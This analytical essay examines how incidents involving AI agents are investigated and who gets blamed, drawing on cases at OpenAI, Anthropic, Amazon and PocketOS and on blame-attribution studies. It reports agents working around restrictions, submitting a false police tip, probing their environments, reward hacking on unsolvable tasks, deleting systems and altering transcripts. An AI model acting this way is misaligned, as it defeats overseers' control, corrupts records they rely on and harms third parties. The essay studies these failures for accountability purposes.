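They also found that agents had altered about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a new kind of problem for accident analysis, since a crashed car does not edit its sensor data. Investigators of agent incidents therefore need at least one record that the agent could not change.

### Two months without feedback

People at OpenAI received warnings but did not connect them, whereas in a case at Anthropic there seems to have been no warning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month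 delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In STAMP's terms, this is a failure of feedback. Anthropic could start and stop its models, but nobody there learned in time what this one had sent. The police marked the tip as spam, so a complaint from them was unlikely. Investigators looking for the last human involved might find only someone who had started a run in July and had no reason to think about it again. If a customer that kept logs for 30 days had been equally slow to notice, the transcript would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

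Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is a strong remedy by healthcare's ranking because it works even if nobody is paying attention. But some of the unintended actions happened during other internal use, which the suspension doesn't cover, so the company still needs a way to find out what its models have done there.

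### Rogue agents and careless organisations

News reports often call the agent in such cases "rogue", as ABC News did in the PocketOS case. Calling an agent rogue implies that the search for causes can end with its decision. In the OpenAI case, stopping there would leave out the people who reduced the monitoring, let the test continue and restarted it after the repair.

A more technical explanation can have the same effect. *V&V takes on OpenAI’s long-horizon incidents* (2026) examines OpenAI's public account of some other incidents from the viewpoint of verification and validation, the engineering discipline of checking that a system meets its requirements. In one, a model acted without asking the user first, although OpenAI's published rules for its models required it to ask. One remedy was to train the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. The account never mentioned the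 rule, so nothing prompted readers to ask why OpenAI's tests had missed the breach.

A purely organisational account also leaves out what the model learned in training. If an inquiry at OpenAI had covered only the missed warnings and the restart, it would have recommended better communication and a clear right to halt tests, but the model would have kept whatever habits it had learned. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and some earned rewards for completing tasks by unintended means. The company says only that this may have contributed to the incident.

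The choice of tasks also mattered. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. A persistent agent with an impossible task and no accepted way to give up has a strong incentive to cheat. This could be a reason to give agents an accepted way to report that they are stuck, which neither a rule for on-call staff nor a stronger barrier would provide.

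The model's own contribution is harder to judge. The 95 per cent figure suggests that it was large, but the comparison depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI had started and how long each could keep working. The released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour was not unique to one experimental system.

How deeply an inquiry should examine the AI's training depends partly on who conducts it. PocketOS cannot retrain Claude, so it has good reason to focus on tokens, backups and approvals, as long as it also reports the agent's behaviour to Anthropic. A developer controls both the training and the oversight, so it should examine both.

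At OpenAI, the two may be parts of one causal chain. OpenAI states that the agents behind the July activity had trained while unauthorised communication and internet access were possible. If the May observation had led someone to close those routes or pause the training, the model might not have learned to look for them. If so, the failure to pass on a warning helped produce the behaviour that staff later failed to stop. Testing this would require the kind of retraining experiment that METR describes.

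## Why do inquiries blame the supervisor whatever the method?

Even when an analyst uses AcciMap or CAST to trace a failure to causes beyond the supervisor, the supervisor may still take the blame because of pressures that no accident-analysis method controls. People who read the findings have their own intuitions about fault, the organisation running the inquiry may have something to lose, and the law may require an answer that leaves out most of the analysis.

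### When the driver and the car both err

In the best-known experiments on shared blame (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020), participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver, each either a person or a machine. In the cases most like Tempe, the main driver kept going towards a pedestrian, the backup did not step in, and the pedestrian died. Participants then rated each driver's blame or causal responsibility on a 100-point scale.

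| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Repeat with other comparison cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between killing one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Stories laid out as newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Repeat of study 4 with a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The human was judged more harshly than the AI in all five studies, but the gap was smallest in the largest and most representative sample. The tendency therefore seems real but may be small.

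Having the last chance to act made no consistent difference. Backup drivers got lower ratings than main drivers in two studies, slightly higher ratings in one, and about the same in the other two. These participants seem to have blamed a human backup driver more for being human than for having the last chance to act. When only one driver had made a mistake, they blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine.

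Participants also blamed the machine less when a person was present. They gave a machine at the wheel 57 points if its backup was human and 68 if its backup was another machine, for the same error. A company that adds a human approver to its agent may therefore reduce the blame on both the agent and itself, even if the approver catches no errors.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in an office setting. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined being that human, although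 people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. The difference was about as large for a filing error as for serious misconduct.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People saw the AI as following instructions within fixed limits, so they attributed the faulty judgement to the human. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and every scenario involved bank loans, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. But the scenarios closely resemble the work of a clerk who approves an agent's payments.

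### When the AI gets more of the blame

People blame an AI more when it clearly chooses for itself, as the autonomy explanation predicts. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments in which a user told an AI to make money and the AI hacked bank accounts. When the hacking was the AI's own idea, participants gave the AI 74 points of blame and the user 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI got 47 and the user 87. Participants still judged people more harshly than AIs for the same choice. When an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack accounts to get it, the person got 94.

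Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer had skipped its security tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the user as less of a cause and less to blame than in the version without a developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. An accident report that describes the people who designed the supervisor's job might have a similar effect on readers, which would be a point in favour of AcciMap's list of actors.

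Other studies found no bias against the human, or found the opposite bias. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people and found that they blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine. In the stories they used, however, the human and the machine acted independently, and neither supervised the other. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, found that 321 participants generally gave the AI more responsibility for shared decisions, including decisions that turned out well.

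People can also judge machines more harshly than humans when the two cause separate crashes. *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes experiments led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University in which people assigned more blame for a crash caused by automation than for an equivalent one caused by a human driver. These experiments provide little evidence about how people divide blame when both have failed. *Road rage against the machine* (2025) reports the same bias in the language model GPT-4, but not in GPT-3.5. Companies that use a model to investigate incidents should therefore test it for bias against both machines and humans.

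Perceived responsibility also depends on how much of the work the AI does. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* used an imagined legal decision. As the AI's part in the decision grew, the human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8.

People do not always blame the human, then, but they are more likely to when both the human and the AI have failed and the human appears to be in charge. A job title such as "approver" makes a supervisor appear to be in charge.

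### A control that nobody could use

A supervisor can appear to be in charge without being so. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that observers assign more responsibility to a person who had the option of taking control, even when that person lacked the time or ability to use it. Passi and Singh found that builders of agents put more effort into letting people intervene than into showing them what the agent is doing. If a clerk has a button to reject a payment but can't see the amount beside it, she has little power to prevent a loss, but the button may increase the blame she gets for one.

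The supervisor may see her responsibility differently. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone and choose how to respond in ten critical situations. The software let them select from six actions, four, two or only one. Those with one action felt less responsible after a crash than the other groups, although they could also have refused to act. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, which would make a supervisor feel responsible without giving her useful control.

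Mock-jury studies in radiology suggest that intuitions about blame can change with the evidence. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people were more likely to consider a radiologist legally culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Telling them the AI's error rates softened this judgement. The same figures would be useful to an inquiry into oversight, because a supervisor who has seen many false alarms has some reason to dismiss the next one.

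*Medical malpractice and AI* (Radiology Business) describes a later test by the same research group, in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. One of the researchers told AJMC (2026) that jurors sided with the patient more often if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if the radiologist had read it twice. Reading twice takes longer, so a hospital that sets a tight schedule could increase its radiologists' legal risk. Penn State adds that jurors in the earlier work were more lenient towards a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. If real juries behave this way, supervisors have a legal reason to defer to the AI they are supposed to check.

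### Amazon's "user error"

Investigators also have interests that can affect whom they blame. A supervisor seldom writes the official account of an accident, but her employer or the maker of the AI often does. Amazon was both employer and maker in its December 2025 outage. These interests do not always lead to blaming the user. Crane, who was PocketOS's founder and probably the agent's user, blamed his suppliers.

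The Financial Times reported the outage in early 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to a summary of the report by GeekWire, a technology news site, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon said publicly the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the outage affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about the interruption.

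Amazon's argument is partly sound. People decide what an agent is allowed to do. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if it had been given narrower access rights, and an engineer or an ordinary script with the same rights could have done the same damage. Restricting those rights is also a stronger remedy than telling an agent to be careful, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

But "not AI" doesn't follow, because the access rights and Kiro's decision both pass the but-for test. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same mistake but says that none did. It would be more useful to know how often engineers and agents with identical rights delete a working environment when trying to fix a fault. The Decoder quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and saying it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, but Amazon's public statement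 gives no rates to check this against.

"User error" also doesn't specify who erred. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the access rights or known how broad they were. Before the outage, AWS had not required a second person to review such changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If a wrong setting were the whole explanation, correcting it would have been enough, so the new rule suggests that Amazon also saw a weakness in its oversight. The rule could equally be a precaution. Healthcare's ranking of remedies also treats adding a second reviewer as a weak remedy.

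Amazon had a commercial reason to protect Kiro's reputation. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company sells the tool and that its managers had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use among staff. An AcciMap analyst would ask whether that goal made engineers more willing to let Kiro work alone, but no public evidence answers this. The newspaper's sources may have had motives too, since Gizmodo reports that Amazon's engineers would have preferred rival tools.

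Even the number of incidents is disputed. The Financial Times described a second outage involving AI, and Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement seems to be about which part of the company was involved.

Amazon says it examines incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, but its statement gives a conclusion without the analysis. The statement leaves out what the engineer asked Kiro to do, and whether anyone foresaw the deletion and could have refused it.

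### What the reporting rules require

Lawmakers could make companies answer those questions. Three recent sets of rules deal with reports of serious AI incidents, but none expressly requires anyone to examine how human oversight was designed.

| Rules | Who reports | Required information about causes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action |
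| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | The chain of events, and a root-cause analysis centred on the model's outputs |
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Developers of frontier models | None beyond a short, plain description of the incident |

Article 73 comes closest, because of two other articles in the Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisations using those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator following up an incident could ask whether anyone had broken these rules. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will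 probably have little effect before then. Even after that, an agent that only pays invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk.

Ezell and colleagues noticed that the third draft of the EU code required a root-cause analysis without explaining how to do one. The final code is more specific about what the analysis should describe, which is the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A company could list a human approval as a failed safeguard, but the code doesn't require it to explain why the approval failed. The model's developer may not know why, because the clerk's employer controls her daily quota and perhaps her screen.

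SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly serves to alert authorities to critical safety incidents. A developer has 15 days to report one to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law covers only very serious events, and the PocketOS deletion would be well below that threshold.

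A short deadline makes sense for warning people, but not for causal analysis. The cause a company can name within 15 days is likely to be what Rasmussen would have called a familiar one. Article 73 allows for this by letting a provider send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

### Fault in percentages

Courts have a different task, which can include dividing fault between the parties. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 Florida crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in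 February 2026, but Tesla could still appeal.

The driver's distraction resembles Vasquez's. The NTSB in effect chose a main cause for the Tempe crash, but this jury did not have to, because it could find against both the driver and the company. The people suing also had a strong incentive to investigate the car's design, because a company can pay far more than a driver.

Awad and colleagues had predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both the driver and the car had erred. This jury put most of the fault on the human but also held Tesla partly responsible, though one verdict cannot refute a prediction about juries in general. Awad and colleagues also cite the precedent that before the 1960s, courts usually blamed drivers for injuries in car crashes, and manufacturers did not have to make cars safer in a crash until new laws were passed.

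Dividing blame by percentage has its own drawbacks for anyone trying to improve oversight. The shares must add up to 100, so a defendant gains by making the supervisor look worse. A party whom nobody brings into the case may get no share. Engineers also can't tell from a figure of 33 per cent which alert or instruction to change.

### An investigator with legal powers

An independent public body could remove some of these pressures, because it would have no product to defend. With legal powers, it could also collect evidence from several companies. To explain the PocketOS deletion properly, an investigator would need Crane's session log and approval setting, Cursor's records of what its tool displayed, Anthropic's information about the model, and Railway's account of the recovery. No single company holds all of these.

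Voluntary access has proved a poor substitute. OpenAI decided which weeks the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could examine. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators also relied on an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits and warned that this reliance could weaken the investigation.

That figure also supports the objection that a public body would be expensive. An agency that needs AI to read transcripts must either pay for it or rely on the companies it investigates. It would also have to compete with those companies for staff and protect details that could help an attacker. It could investigate only a small share of incidents, and it might be too slow. The NTSB took about 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash, and Uber had changed its software long before then.

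An investigating body could handle the number of cases by choosing a few revealing ones, as transport accident investigators already do. Delay matters less for findings about people's work than for findings about a particular model. A model may be obsolete within a year, but an approval request that leaves out the important fact could also mislead someone supervising the next model.

A permanent board may be harder to secure. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed major cybersecurity incidents but could not compel anyone to give evidence. The government dismissed its members in January 2025.

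Independence alone would not be enough. The NTSB was independent, had legal powers and understood automation complacency, yet it put Vasquez's distraction first in the statement of probable cause that Congress requires it to issue. A law creating a body to investigate AI accidents could instead require a finding on what the supervisor knew, what she could see and control, and how long she had to act. Lawmakers could add the same questions to existing reporting rules at much lower cost, though companies would then be reporting on themselves.

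### Do the careless escape?

Safety investigators usually promise not to assign blame, so that people will speak openly, but this may let careless people escape responsibility. Someone who streams a television show while supervising a test car has arguably done something wrong, and a report that lists dozens of contributory factors can make that lapse look trivial. Companies could benefit even more. A firm that knew its approvers had no time to read what they were approving could call this a "systemic issue", promise improvements and pay nothing.

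However, a blame-free inquiry need not replace a court. The NTSB's inquiry did not prevent Vasquez's prosecution. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber before the agency finished, so its refusal to assign blame cannot explain that decision. Victims can also sue, and the threat of a large award gives a company a reason to fix its approval window, which a recommendation alone may not do.

Sharing evidence between the two proceedings creates a problem. If prosecutors can use what the clerk tells a safety investigator, her lawyer will advise her to say nothing, but if they can use none of the investigator's evidence, the people harmed may lose their best proof. American transport law compromises by barring the NTSB's conclusions from civil suits for damages while letting litigants use its investigators' factual reports.

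For AI agents, a similar rule could separate records from interviews. Courts would get the logs, screens and access settings, which exist whether or not anyone confesses. The safety inquiry would keep to itself the clerk's account of why she approved the payment. This would sometimes protect a supervisor who admitted in an interview that she had not cared. It should protect companies less, because a court could still demand written records such as a daily quota of three hundred payments.
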